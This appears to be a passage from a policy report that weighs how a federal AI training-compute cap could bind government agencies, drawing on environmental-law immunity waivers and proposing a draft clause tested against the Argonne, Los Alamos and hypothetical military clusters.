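A training cap needs a much shorter grace period than a cleanup. The Energy Department already had its mixed waste and could not get rid of it without new equipment, but an agency can obey a training cap by not starting a run, which requires no new technology and saves money. If agencies had three years without penalties, they could use that time to train larger models.

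Runs already in progress are the main exception. An agency can usually save a checkpoint and pause without losing its work, although leaving the chips idle could be expensive. Congress might let the agency finish a run it had declared in advance, up to a fixed total. That would encourage agencies to start large runs while the bill was pending, so the protection should cover only runs that began before the bill was introduced.

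Agencies may also need time to install meters and set up reliable logs. An inventory like the one in the 1992 Act would help. Each agency could have, say, 30 days to list its clusters, their chips and any large runs in progress. An agency without proper records could then agree a plan with the regulator and avoid fines for the missing records while it kept to the plan. The plan would not excuse exceeding the cap or cover any cluster the agency had left off the list.

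A "good cause" clause like Hanford's would be risky even for record-keeping, because the federal regulator and the agency it regulates both answer to the president and could agree to keep extending the deadline. The statute could allow one extension of a few months and require the regulator to publish the original date beside the new one. Until the agency's records were ready, the statute could limit it to runs small enough for an inspector to check by counting chips.

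## Whether federal facilities complied better after the waivers

Serious violations at federal hazardous-waste sites became much rarer in the decade after the 1992 Act exposed agencies to fines. It is harder to tell how much the fines contributed, because EPA began measuring violations only after the Act, and during the same years the government was closing weapons plants and spending far more on cleanup.

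### The hazardous-waste record

EPA's compliance rate for federal sites that generate, treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste rose from 44% in 1993 to 88% in 1998 and was about 90% in 2018, according to *Feds Still Improving 25 Years After Passage of the Federal Facility Compliance Act*, an article on FedCenter, a government website for environmental managers. The rate is the share of inspected sites without "significant non-compliance", EPA's term for the most serious violations.

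Siegel's *Report on federal facilities environmental compliance* (2004) quoted an EPA report that gave a different starting rate, 55% in fiscal 1993, rising to 94% in 2002. The 55% figure is probably better. EarthVision Environmental News' *Federal Facilities Get Compliance Report Card* (2000) reported an increase of "about 33 percent" by 1998, and a rise of 33 percentage points to 88% implies a start of 55%.

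The table sets these rates beside those for the Clean Water Act, under which agencies stayed immune from punitive fines.

| Fiscal year | Hazardous waste (RCRA) | Clean Water Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 44% or 55% | 94% |
| 1998 | 88% | 61.5% |
| 2001 | – | 52% |
| 2002 | 94% | Roughly 65% |
| 2018 | About 90% | – |

President Bush signed the 1992 Act in the first week of fiscal year 1993, so even the 1993 rate mostly reflects the period after the Act. The older evidence is patchy. May (1993), in *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio & the Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992*, cites congressional findings that agencies' compliance with environmental law lagged 10 to 15% behind private industry's, and a 1986 GAO study in which half of federal hazardous-waste handlers had broken at least one rule.

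That year, GAO's *Hazardous Waste* found that over half of the civilian federal sites cited for violations were still out of compliance at least six months later. GAO noted that regulators had seldom gone further than a warning letter. Compliance was clearly poor before 1992, but GAO counted violations of any kind and EPA later counted only serious ones, so their figures can't be combined into a single trend.

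A high compliance rate on EPA's measure can also hide many smaller violations. Between 2020 and 2024, inspectors found violations at 4,661 of the 5,499 large waste generators they visited, public and private, according to E&E News' *Watchdog: EPA, states behind on hazardous waste inspections*.

The 2018 figure is also getting old. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025* describes individual cases at federal sites, such as an agreement with the Forest Service to replace outdated sewage equipment in Virginia, but gives no compliance rate. A new rate might be based on fewer inspections. *EPA's Enforcement Report Press Release*, from EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data, found that the number of RCRA inspections in the first ten months of President Trump's second term was the second lowest in 20 years.

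### What the water figures can and cannot test

The Clean Water Act, which lacks a similar waiver, looks like a natural comparison. Federal compliance with it fell by more than 40 percentage points between 1993 and 2001, while compliance with hazardous-waste law rose steeply. Siegel reported that the trade newsletter Inside EPA had suggested fewer inspections and the missing waiver as causes of the decline. He added that site managers struggle to get money for environmental work without a clear demand from a regulator.

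The missing waiver cannot explain the whole pattern, because agencies were already immune from punitive fines in 1993, when 94% of sites complied. It could have contributed to the later decline. Some lower courts had allowed such fines before the Supreme Court ruled them out in April 1992, and managers may have taken a few years to learn of the change.

But the water figures vary too much for this explanation to fit well. In 1988 GAO found 20% of 150 major federal facilities out of compliance, twice the rate for private industry. On these figures, compliance rose from about 80% to 94% and then fell to 52% within 13 years. Changes in inspection or counting probably explain some of that variation.

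The two rates also come from different evidence. The hazardous-waste rate depends on what inspectors find. Under the Clean Water Act, sites test their own discharges and report the results. Serious reporting failures can count as significant non-compliance, so a new reporting system could lower the water rate without any change in how much a site polluted.

The Safe Drinking Water Act weakens the comparison further. EarthVision Environmental News reported that federal compliance with the act stayed above 90% from 1993 to 1998, although Congress did not allow punitive fines against agencies until 1996. Agencies can evidently comply well without such fines, at least where the rules are familiar and the work is routine.

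Superfund provides some evidence of how agencies behaved under a waiver that stayed vague. Courts had agreed with the government that the statute's waiver for state cleanup laws did not cover sites the government no longer owned. At many former military sites, the Army Corps of Engineers decided for itself whether more cleanup was necessary. Peters reported that six states checked 66 sites where the Corps had decided to do nothing more, and found that 32 needed further work. The states probably chose sites where they already doubted the Corps's decision, so its overall error rate may have been much lower.

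A better test would compare federal and private sites under both RCRA and the Clean Water Act over the same years. If private hazardous-waste sites improved just as much after 1992, the waiver would explain little of the federal improvement. Davies and Probst (2001) concluded in *Regulating Government* that the available data were too poor for a full comparison of public and private polluters. The figures are consistent with fines having helped, but they are weak evidence for it.

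### Public bodies and private firms

The best statistical comparison covers other laws and mostly local governments. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared public and private facilities that do similar work. Their air-pollution data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and their drinking-water data covered 4,277 utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. They adjusted for factors such as the facility's size, its past violations and the income of the surrounding county.

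Public facilities broke the rules more often than private ones under both laws. A public power plant or hospital was about 9% more likely than a similar private one to be out of compliance with the Clean Air Act in a given year, and about 20% more likely to be a "high-priority" violator. Public water utilities committed about 14% more health violations, such as exceeding a limit on a contaminant, and about 29% more monitoring violations, such as failing to test the water or report the results. These percentages are relative to the average rate. High-priority air violations were uncommon, so the 20% difference amounted to about one extra facility in a hundred.

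Regulators were also more lenient with public violators. A public power plant or hospital that broke air-pollution rules was about 20% less likely to receive a financial penalty than a private one. The differences in other air-pollution sanctions and in formal action against water utilities were smaller and not statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the water result still matters because their data include almost every facility. Such complete data can show that the difference existed in those years, but chance could still have produced it.

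They attribute the pattern to politics. A company can often raise its prices to pay for new equipment, but a public manager has to persuade elected officials to fund it. An agency is also more likely than a company to win an appeal to politicians or the courts, which makes penalizing it riskier for the regulator. The Defense Department's campaign against EPA's fines in Alaska fits this account well.

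But federal agencies made up only 64 of the 532 public power plants and hospitals, and 73 of the 3,797 public water utilities. Most of the others belonged to local governments. Unlike a military base, which gets its money from Congress, a city utility answers to voters who pay its water bills. A city also cannot classify its records, and no president can order EPA to leave it alone. When Konisky and Teodoro separated the levels of government, federal facilities still committed more violations than private ones under both laws. The results for penalties were more mixed, probably because the groups were small.

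A 1996 waiver opened federal water systems to punitive fines, yet some fifteen years later they still violated the rules more often than private systems. The fines may have narrowed the gap without closing it, but the study did not cover the years before the waiver. It also did not cover RCRA.

### Closing the Red Hill tanks

In November 2021, jet fuel from the Navy's underground tanks at Red Hill, Hawaii, contaminated a well that supplied thousands of military families. On 6 December the state's health department ordered the Navy to suspend fuel operations, install a water treatment plant, make repairs and plan to empty the tanks, according to Honolulu Civil Beat's *US Government Sues Hawaii Over Order To Defuel Red Hill Facility* (2022).

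Hawaii acted under its own law on underground tanks. A separate section of RCRA requires federal agencies to obey such laws, and Congress had rewritten that section's waiver in 2005 to resemble the one in the 1992 Act. This left little basis for claiming immunity.

The Navy's main argument concerned the limits of Hawaii's law, which allowed emergency orders only against an "imminent peril". The Justice Department said the Navy was already dealing with the emergency and that the state's emergency powers did not cover the site's long-term problems (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Feds take Hawaii to court over Red Hill defueling order*, 2022). The department wanted the state to decide the future of the whole site through the ordinary permit process (Stars and Stripes, 2022).

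The Navy said in January 2022 that it would comply, but the government went to court in February. In March, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin decided to close the site permanently. The state then issued a new order to empty and close the tanks, and the Navy gave up its right to contest it, according to the Hawaiʻi Department of Health's *Navy waives right to contest DOH Red Hill Emergency Order* (2022). The military had removed almost all the fuel by early 2024.

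The waiver let Hawaii issue a legal order that the Navy had to answer, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin decided to close the Red Hill fuel tanks, which is about as much as a regulator could want. But protesters had been demanding closure for weeks, and the victims included military families, so Austin might have closed the tanks without the order. A fine for past violations played no obvious part in his decision.

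Compensation has been slower and has come through a different waiver, the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for negligence. In June 2026 the government paid $17 million to 629 people, or about $27,000 each, and affected service members received nothing, according to Jowers (2026) in *Feds pay out $17M to families sickened by Navy's fuel-contaminated water in Hawaii*. The two lawsuits involved cover more than 6,500 claims, according to Honoré (2026) in *$17 Million In Court Settlements Is Coming To Red Hill Families*.

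An agency could much more easily dispute that a training run poses "imminent peril", because nobody would be ill yet. A regulator's power to stop a run should therefore depend only on the amount of compute.

### New Mexico's fines at Los Alamos

New Mexico has relied more heavily on fines, which the 1992 Act lets it impose on the Energy Department for hazardous-waste violations at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Part of the dispute concerns "legacy" waste from the 1940s to the 1990s, which the state wants the department to move to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in southern New Mexico. The repository is nearly half full, according to the New Mexico Environment Department's *NMED acts to hold DOE accountable for legacy waste* (2026).

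On 11 February 2026, New Mexico announced three enforcement actions with nearly $16 million in fines, according to Nuclear News' *New Mexico holds DOE's feet to fire in removal of LANL waste* (2026). The state also began changing the repository's permit to require the Department of Energy to prioritize the old waste. The New York Times' *New Mexico Rebukes Federal Agency Over Nuclear Waste at Los Alamos* attributed the fines to violations of groundwater standards near the laboratory.

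If part of the $16 million in fines rests on state water law instead of hazardous-waste law, the department could argue that no equally clear waiver applies to that part.

One of the orders named the Energy Department, its nuclear weapons agency, the laboratory's operator Triad, and N3B, the company that cleans up old waste. The department and N3B disputed the alleged violations in the department's *Request for Hearing and Answer to Compliance Order* and asked for a hearing under the state's rules. They contested the order much as a private company would, which is roughly what Congress wanted in 1992.

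The department and the state also disagree about how to contain a plume of toxic chromium that the department discovered in the groundwater in 2004. The department had been pumping clean water underground to contain it, but the state withdrew its permission on 18 November 2025 (ExchangeMonitor, *DOE, NMED discussing plume strategy after state again blocks injections*, 2026). In June 2026 the department was publicly asking to restart (Department of Energy, *DOE Environmental Management Los Alamos Advocates for Responsible Restart of Chromium Plume*, 2026). Stronger state control therefore doesn't always speed up the work, though it can prevent a remedy that the state considers unsafe.

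That month the state also rejected the laboratory's application to renew its hazardous-waste permit and gave the department and its contractors 120 days to submit a new application, according to ExchangeMonitor's *New Mexico disapproves Los Alamos hazardous waste permit, seeks changes* (2026).

The fines have not solved the waste problem so far. On 4 December 2026, New Mexico said that 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at Los Alamos posed a significant risk. It moved to revoke the repository's hazardous-waste permit and impose stiffer sanctions, according to ABC News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab pose* (2026). KRWG's report of the same title (2026) described the drums as deteriorating.

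Losing the permit would probably worry the department more than $16 million in fines. The laboratory spends billions of dollars a year, and the repository is the only one of its kind in the country, so closing it would disrupt cleanup at other federal sites too. The lack of an alternative also makes it hard for New Mexico to carry out the threat, because the state wants the drums to go to the repository.

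### How much credit fines deserve

The end of the Cold War may also have helped improve compliance after 1992. The Energy Department had stopped production at Fernald and Rocky Flats in 1989, and the military was closing bases. Plants that made less waste had fewer chances to mishandle it. But there were 2,580 federal hazardous-waste sites in fiscal 1994, according to GAO's *EPA's Penalties for Hazardous Waste Violations* (1997), and most had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, so the end of weapons production could explain only part of the large rise in the overall rate.

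Cleanup budgets also grew quickly. The Energy Department's more than doubled between 1990 and the mid-1990s. Some of this money would have come without fines, because Congress was already alarmed by conditions at the weapons plants. But the threat of a fine may also have helped managers obtain money, as Siegel's remark suggests. If so, the larger budgets were partly a result of the waiver.

Agencies had other reasons to produce less waste, including savings that made prevention worthwhile even without the threat of fines. The Department of Energy reported that its sites carried out 650 waste-prevention projects in 1998, with estimated savings of $159 million. Its prevention programme had direct operating costs of $22 million that year.

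Inspections are the hardest factor to separate from fines, because the 1992 Act strengthened both, along with EPA's power to issue orders. More frequent inspections can improve behaviour, but they can also affect the compliance rate by changing which sites are counted. If inspectors visited the worst sites first and added better-run ones later, the rate would rise even if no site improved.

The fines EPA collected were small. GAO counted 28 RCRA penalty cases against federal agencies by October 1996. Only 11 had ended, and the agencies had agreed to pay $623,000 in cash and spend about $1.5 million on environmental projects. At the El Centro naval air facility in California, 20 months of negotiation cost the two sides an estimated $127,000, more than the $100,000 the Navy paid in cash. These totals exclude fines by states, which brought many cases of their own.

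These sums were too small to affect agencies' budgets much, so any large effect on compliance probably came from the threat of a fine and the embarrassment of receiving one. EPA officials told GAO that publicity and the possible need to request special funding were strong incentives to comply. The officials were defending their own programme, but their explanation fits the small payments better than the idea that agencies feared a serious financial loss.

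EPA's power to fine agencies also lets it encourage them to look for their own violations. If an agency finds a violation through a regular audit, reports it within 21 days, fixes it within 60 days and meets several other conditions, EPA drops the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was.

The 1992 Act probably improved compliance, and fines probably contributed. The timing is consistent with this, the improvement lasted for decades, and regulators gained powers they had previously lacked. But nobody can separate the effect of the fines from that of the inspections and orders that came with them. The record also provides little evidence about deliberate violations, because the most common problems FedCenter lists are failures to identify, label or manage waste properly.

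A training cap would be even harder to evaluate, because the government would conduct so few large training runs. Congress could not wait for a compliance rate before judging whether the penalties were strong enough, because a single violation might be the training run the cap was meant to prevent.

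## A draft waiver for a training cap, tested on three government clusters

A fairly short clause can contain most of the wording that agencies and courts found missing from pollution law. No member of Congress has proposed the example below. It caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill (S. 2938), and requires a regulator's approval for any run above 10²⁵, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill.

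### The clause

> (a) In this Act, "person" includes every department, agency and instrumentality of the United States, every State, and every company or university that operates computers for any of them.

Without this line, a court would probably presume that "person" leaves out the government. Naming the states covers public universities that run federal laboratories.

> (b) No person may carry out, order, pay for or knowingly supply computing for a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. All computing that contributes to one model counts as a single run, wherever it takes place. Computing done before this Act took effect does not count.

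An agency could otherwise stay under the cap by moving a partly trained model to another laboratory. The words "order" and "pay for" cover an agency that hires a company to do the training. The exception for earlier computing lets scientists keep adapting existing models, some of which already exceed the cap.

> (c) No run may exceed 10²⁵ operations unless the Regulator approved it in writing before it began. A failure by the Regulator to reply does not count as approval. The owner and the operator of the cluster must both sign the application, keep full records and admit the Regulator's inspectors.

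Kentucky could not require permits from Army bases because Congress had ordered agencies to meet "requirements" without mentioning permits. The draft's last sentence is meant to stop an agency from treating the lack of an answer as permission, because a president can now leave a regulator's seats empty.

> (d) The United States waives its immunity from every requirement and penalty in this Act. These include approvals, inspections, fees, orders, injunctions, and punitive or coercive fines, even for a single run that has ended. This list does not limit the waiver.

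The Energy Department avoided a $250,000 fine at Fernald because Congress had not clearly consented to punitive fines. The draft waiver's last sentence stops a court from concluding that something is excluded because it isn't listed as an example, as Justice Souter did with RCRA.

> (e) The maximum fine is twice what it would cost to rent the computing for the whole run. An agency must pay from the budget of the programme that ordered the run, and a contractor may not charge its fine to the government. A court must halt an unlawful run and may order the violator to delete the model.

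This fine depends on the size of the run instead of the number of days. Unlike current procurement law, the rule for contractors makes no exception for written instructions from the government. The draft uses the word "must" because the Supreme Court let the Navy continue its training exercises in the bombing and sonar cases.

> (f) The Regulator may issue orders and fines to a federal agency without any other official's consent. Any State may sue an agency or contractor over a violation, with no waiting period. Any State or individual may also sue a contractor on behalf of the United States and keep a quarter of the fine.

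The regulator probably cannot sue another agency, so the clause lets the states sue instead. A state that cannot show an injury of its own could still sue a contractor on the government's behalf.

The weakness of such suits is that the government can usually end them. Under the False Claims Act, the main law of this kind, the Justice Department can take over a private person's case and ask the court to dismiss it. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023). Congress could try to remove that power for AI cases, but a court might then decide that the suits took too much authority from the president.

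> (g) The President may exempt one named run from the 10²⁶ limit, in writing and before it begins, if national security requires it. The exemption must state the agency, the cluster, the purpose, the end date and a limit of at most 10²⁷ operations. It takes effect when the armed services and intelligence committees receive it. An exempt run does not need the Regulator's approval, but every other duty still applies. A judge may examine secret records in private to review whether these conditions are met and to count a run's operations. No other law or privilege excuses a run on security grounds.

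Unlike RCRA's year-long site exemptions, this exemption covers a single run and requires advance notice. The final sentence is meant to stop the government from asking a judge to excuse a run that the president has not exempted, as the Justice Department tried to do for xAI's turbines.

### Equinox and Solstice at Argonne

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, is planning two AI supercomputers for open science. Equinox will have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Solstice will have 100,000, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. Both are part of the Genesis Mission, a national programme led by the department to speed up research with AI.

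The project seems to be running late. NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026, but Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* describes both machines as still "in the planning stages". In late November, Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, so Equinox was probably not running yet.

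The time these machines would need to exceed the cap depends on how much of their top speed a training run can use. A Blackwell chip can perform roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If a run achieves 40% of that, a reasonable assumption for a well-run project, each chip performs about 9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

| Machine | Chips | Useful FLOP per second | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
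|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox | 10,000 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 13 days | 129 days |
| Solstice | 100,000 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 31 hours | 13 days |

These times are for one project using the whole machine, which would be unusual at a laboratory that shares its computers among many scientists. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could cut the times roughly in half.

Published speeds can overstate how fast a machine trains a model. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* gives the two machines a combined speed of up to 2,200 exaflops (2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second), at which they would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 76 minutes. That speed is about 22 times the useful training rate assumed above, and it probably refers to very low-precision arithmetic, which suits running a finished model better than training one.

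The clause would bind the Energy Department, which owns the laboratory; UChicago Argonne, the company that runs it; and the department's commercial partners. ALCF's *Genesis Mission*, a page from Argonne's computing facility, says that the department and the laboratory are building the machines with Nvidia and Oracle through "public-private partnerships". Oracle might own chips that sit on a government site, or sell some of the chips' computing time to other customers. A cap that applied only to "government-owned clusters" could then fail to cover Equinox at all.

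The Genesis Mission also shows why the cap should count a model's total compute. ALCF describes a shared network that will let scientists train large models and run work at several Energy Department laboratories. A separate consortium will develop common AI models for those scientists to build on. Argonne could train a model to 6 × 10²⁵ operations and Oak Ridge could add another 6 × 10²⁵, without either laboratory exceeding 10²⁶. Under line (b), the combined total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would break the cap.

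A violation at Argonne would be hard to hide. Scientists already have to apply for time on its supercomputers, so a large run has both an application and job logs on record. Many users come from universities and want to publish their results. Tom's Hardware reports that Solstice will be a 200-megawatt system, and the electricity supplier would notice if it ran at full power for two weeks.

This also makes advance approval fairly easy to implement. Argonne could program its job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to users, to stop any project at 10²⁵ operations unless someone entered an approval code. The scheduler would have to add up the operations from every job used to train the same model. An administrator could override it, but it would still prevent most accidental violations.

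If a run went ahead anyway, the regulator could order Argonne to stop, a state could sue, and an employee could sue the contractor for a share of the fine. The president could exempt the run but would have to explain why national security required it. The Genesis Mission's stated aims include strengthening national security, which may make that explanation easier to give.

### A classified machine at Los Alamos

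In July 2026 the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency announced plans for two supercomputers at Los Alamos, named Mission and Vision. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both around Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, with full deployment in 2027 and 2028, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026). The laboratory plans to use Mission for classified weapons work and Vision for unclassified research.

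The announcement gives no chip counts, so outsiders cannot calculate how long Mission would take to reach the cap. The two machines may also not stay in separate categories, since Los Alamos moved an earlier AI supercomputer, Venado, onto a classified network in 2025. An agency could do most of a run on an open machine and finish it on a classified one, which would split the records between two places with different access rules.

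The clause would bind the weapons agency and Triad, the company that runs the laboratory. Triad's managers would have a strong reason to refuse an unlawful order, because Triad could not pass the fine on to the government. But a fine based on the cost of a large training run could be several times Triad's annual fee. Companies might refuse to operate weapons laboratories at that risk, and the Energy Department would probably ask Congress for a lower maximum. Congress could cap a contractor's fine at one year's fee, which would still cancel the money the contractor does the work for.

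Line (d) leaves a gap at Los Alamos. The Energy Department could argue, as it once did about hazardous-waste law, that the Atomic Energy Act exempts its weapons plants from the cap. The clause needs another sentence: "This Act applies notwithstanding the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, except that inspectors must protect nuclear weapons data under that Act." This would keep the secrecy rules in place without letting the department use them to avoid the cap.

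Few people would know about a violation beyond some of Triad's staff and any inspectors with the right clearances. The weapons agency might also know, but it may have ordered the run. New Mexico has more practice than most states at dealing with a secret site because it has enforced hazardous-waste law at Los Alamos. If a law gave its inspectors clearances in advance, the state could become the most useful outside enforcer.

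S. 2938 would work badly here even if it covered federal agencies, because the Energy Department would be testing models from its own laboratories and deciding whether to take enforcement action against its own contractors.

The president could exempt a training run at Los Alamos more easily than one at Argonne, because Los Alamos works mainly on nuclear weapons. The exemption would not cover unrelated work on the same machine. A run to model ageing warheads could go ahead, while training a general-purpose chatbot would remain subject to the cap.

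### A cluster run by the military itself

The Defense Department owns supercomputers, including several at an Army research centre in Vicksburg, Mississippi, but it has apparently not announced one as large as Solstice. Suppose it put 100,000 Blackwell chips on a military base and had only soldiers and civilian employees run them.

Enforcement in this case would depend almost entirely on the new definition of "person", because there would be no contractor to sue. Under the model clause, the department would break the law as soon as it passed 10²⁵ operations without approval.

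Enforcing that would be much harder than at Argonne, because everyone who could see the logs might work for the department. An electricity supplier would notice 200 megawatts of extra demand, but a base with its own power plant might not need one. The regulator would then depend on its own resident inspectors and meters.

The regulator could order the department to stop, but the Secretary of Defense could take the dispute to the president. A state could sue only if it showed an injury, and nobody could collect a share of a contractor's fine. Congress would therefore be the most reliable outside check, but only if it knew about the training run.

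The Pentagon would also challenge the rule that a court "must" halt an unlawful run. It would argue that the president commands the armed forces, and that Congress cannot make a judge stop a military project in wartime. But the Constitution also gives Congress power to fund the military and make rules for it. The exemption would strengthen this counterargument, because it would give the president a lawful way to continue. A court might still hesitate to halt the run if the president said there was no time to notify Congress.

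An exemption would allow up to 10²⁷ operations, which would take these 100,000 chips about 129 days. That much computation is probably enough to respond to most emergencies. The notice to Congress need only be a few pages long, so a department that has weeks to prepare such a run would also have time to write it.

### Thirteen days of fines

Suppose Solstice ran without permission for the 13 days it needs to reach 10²⁶ operations. At RCRA's highest daily rates, a regulator could fine the agency about $1.6 million, and a court could fine it about $1.2 million. The printed text of S. 2938 sets a fine of "not less than" $1 million a day, or at least $13 million for the same period. That fine is for failing to take part in the testing programme, so it would keep growing if the agency still refused after the run ended.

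Lux, which gives a sense of what such machines cost, is one of two supercomputers in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the Energy Department (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). The RCRA fine would be about 0.16% of the deal's value, and the S. 2938 fine about 1.3%.

The RCRA fine is less than half of what 13 days of electricity for Solstice would cost at full power. Solstice would use about 62 million kilowatt-hours in that time, which would cost $4.3 million at seven cents per kilowatt-hour.

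Daily fines also favour bigger machines. Equinox would take 13 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, but Solstice would take only 31 hours, so an agency using Solstice would pay about a tenth of the penalty for the same training.

The model clause avoids this by linking the fine to the cost of the run. If a Blackwell chip rents for $3 an hour, 13 days on Solstice would be worth about $93 million, and the maximum fine would be about $185 million, which is large enough for a programme manager to notice. But the agency would already have the trained model by the time the fine was paid.

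Requiring advance approval means a violation can begin earlier. A run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations on Solstice would last about 14 days. With only a cap, the run would be lawful for the first 13 days unless someone could prove what the agency intended, and a court would then have 31 hours to stop it. If the run also needed approval at 10²⁵ operations, an unapproved run would become unlawful after 31 hours, and a court would have almost 13 days to stop it.

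A missing approval is also easier to prove than an excessive compute count. A judge would need to know only that the run passed 10²⁵ operations and that nobody signed the form. The agency might dispute whether it used 0.9 or 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, but it could hardly dispute that a run several times over the lower threshold had passed it.

Requiring approval has weaknesses too. A president could tell the regulator to approve every Pentagon application, or an agency could skip the application. The requirement would also delay useful science, especially if the regulator were understaffed. Still, for a deliberate run that takes two weeks, requiring approval beforehand probably matters more than the size of the fine afterwards.

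### Cutting off the money

A ban on spending for runs above the cap could be a single sentence: "No funds made available by this or any other Act may be used to begin or continue a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations." It would apply directly to the agency's money, so it would not need to define "person" or waive immunity.

A spending ban's main advantage is that Congress has to pass spending bills regularly. A stand-alone AI bill can wait for years, but a sentence in a spending bill can become law with the rest of the budget. Spending bills can be slow too. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a committee draft in mid-November, six weeks into the fiscal year it was meant to fund.

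The words "or any other Act" matter because Congress divides the budget among several bills. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that other bills fund nuclear weapons programmes. A ban limited to money in the defence bill would cover the military cluster but not Los Alamos. It would also miss Argonne, whose money comes mainly through the energy budget.

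Spending bans have stopped a determined president before. From 2011 onward, Congress barred the government from spending money to move prisoners from Guantánamo Bay to the United States. President Obama wanted to close the prison but left office with it still open. The ban was easy to monitor because nobody could secretly bring a well-known prisoner to an American jail.

A related rule worked less well. Congress had barred the Defense Department from spending money to transfer a Guantánamo prisoner abroad unless it gave 30 days' notice. In 2014 the department sent five Taliban prisoners to Qatar in exchange for an American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, without giving that notice. GAO concluded that the department had broken the spending law and the Antideficiency Act by spending $988,400 on the transfer, but nobody went to prison. The administration argued that waiting would have endangered Bergdahl's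 life and that the notice rule could not constitutionally apply in those circumstances.

The exemption in the model clause also depends on telling Congress first, and a president who thought a training run was urgent might make the same argument. The advantage of the spending ban was that GAO could investigate and publish a finding without proving an injury in court.

Outsiders may find it harder to enforce a spending ban. In 2019 environmental groups sued to stop the government from spending military money on a wall on the Mexican border. The Supreme Court let construction continue during the case because the groups probably had no right to challenge the transfer of funds. A drafter could add that right to a spending ban, but the ban would then look much more like the model clause.

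Partnerships with companies create another gap in the spending ban. If Oracle owned the chips at Argonne and let scientists use them for free, the laboratory might claim that no public money had paid for the run. That argument would probably fail if taxpayers paid for the electricity or the scientists' salaries. If Oracle paid for both, the ban might not apply, but the model clause would still cover Oracle and the laboratory as "persons".

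### Duties placed directly on the Pentagon

Several senators have dealt with the "person" problem more simply, by naming the Defense Department. Senator Elissa Slotkin's S. 4113, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, begins its list of bans with "The Department of Defense is prohibited from using artificial intelligence as follows". The bill would bar the department from using AI to launch a nuclear weapon, to monitor people in the United States without an individual legal basis, or to use lethal force without appropriate human judgment.

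The bill has no training cap and no fines, and it gives nobody outside the government a right to sue. It also lets the Secretary of Defense waive the limit on autonomous weapons for a year at a time. The secretary must certify that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver and that the weapon makes no more errors than trained people doing the same job. Congress must receive notice within five days after the secretary issues the waiver. Solstice could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in five days, so the same deadline would be too slow for a training run.

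S. 4113 requires autonomous weapons to follow the Pentagon's directive "dated January 25, 2023". In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite that directive (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Because the bill specifies the date, a weaker new directive would not weaken the bill's requirement. This approach is worth copying in an AI statute, which could refer to its rules for counting compute by date so that an agency could not change them later.

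Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, comes closer to advance approval. Before the military used high-risk AI in operations, an under secretary, a more senior official, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve it in writing. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice. The bill would also require a clearly identified person, or chain of people, to be accountable for each approved use.

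But the approval rule applies to "operational deployment", which excludes testing and experiments in a controlled environment. A training run on a secure cluster would probably fall outside the rule. The department could build a very capable model and need approval only to use it on a mission.

S. 4656 is stronger on what happens after training. Companies that supply advanced models to the Pentagon would have 72 hours to report a theft of the model and seven days to report alarming behaviour, including automated research toward more powerful AI. The department would then have to tell Congress. These reports could reveal a dangerous model that had stayed under the compute cap because, with better algorithms, it needed less compute to train.

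The bill also has a stricter exemption. If the Pentagon wanted to field an autonomous weapon that the bill otherwise banned, Congress would have to pass a resolution approving it. The committees would have 20 days to consider the resolution, after which it would proceed whether or not they had acted. The Senate could debate it for at most ten hours. Approval would expire after three years.

Congress could use this procedure for training runs above 10²⁷ operations, which the president could not exempt under the model clause. A few weeks' delay would be reasonable for a run that needed more than four months on 100,000 chips. Keeping the run secret would be harder, because S. 4656 requires the resolution to name the weapon. But the text the bill prescribes identifies the weapon only by the date of the Pentagon's request. For a secret run, Congress could use the date alone and put the details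 in a classified document.

The biggest advantage of these direct duties may be political. S. 4113 has not advanced on its own, and AIP's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors. But in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put AI rules for the Pentagon into its annual defence policy bill. Liang reports that the Republican majority accepted language largely following a bill from Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's text would require the military to record how autonomous systems selected targets and to track the systems' failures.

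The Coons–Reed bill probably won support partly because it encourages the military to use AI. The *RAIDA One Pager* (Office of Senator Coons, 2026) says the bill directs the department to "maximize AI adoption" while adding human oversight. It would be harder to win support for a cap on training. The House version of the defence bill leaves more decisions to the Pentagon, and Liang thought the future of the Senate's rules was uncertain. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared it with the Senate committee's draft.

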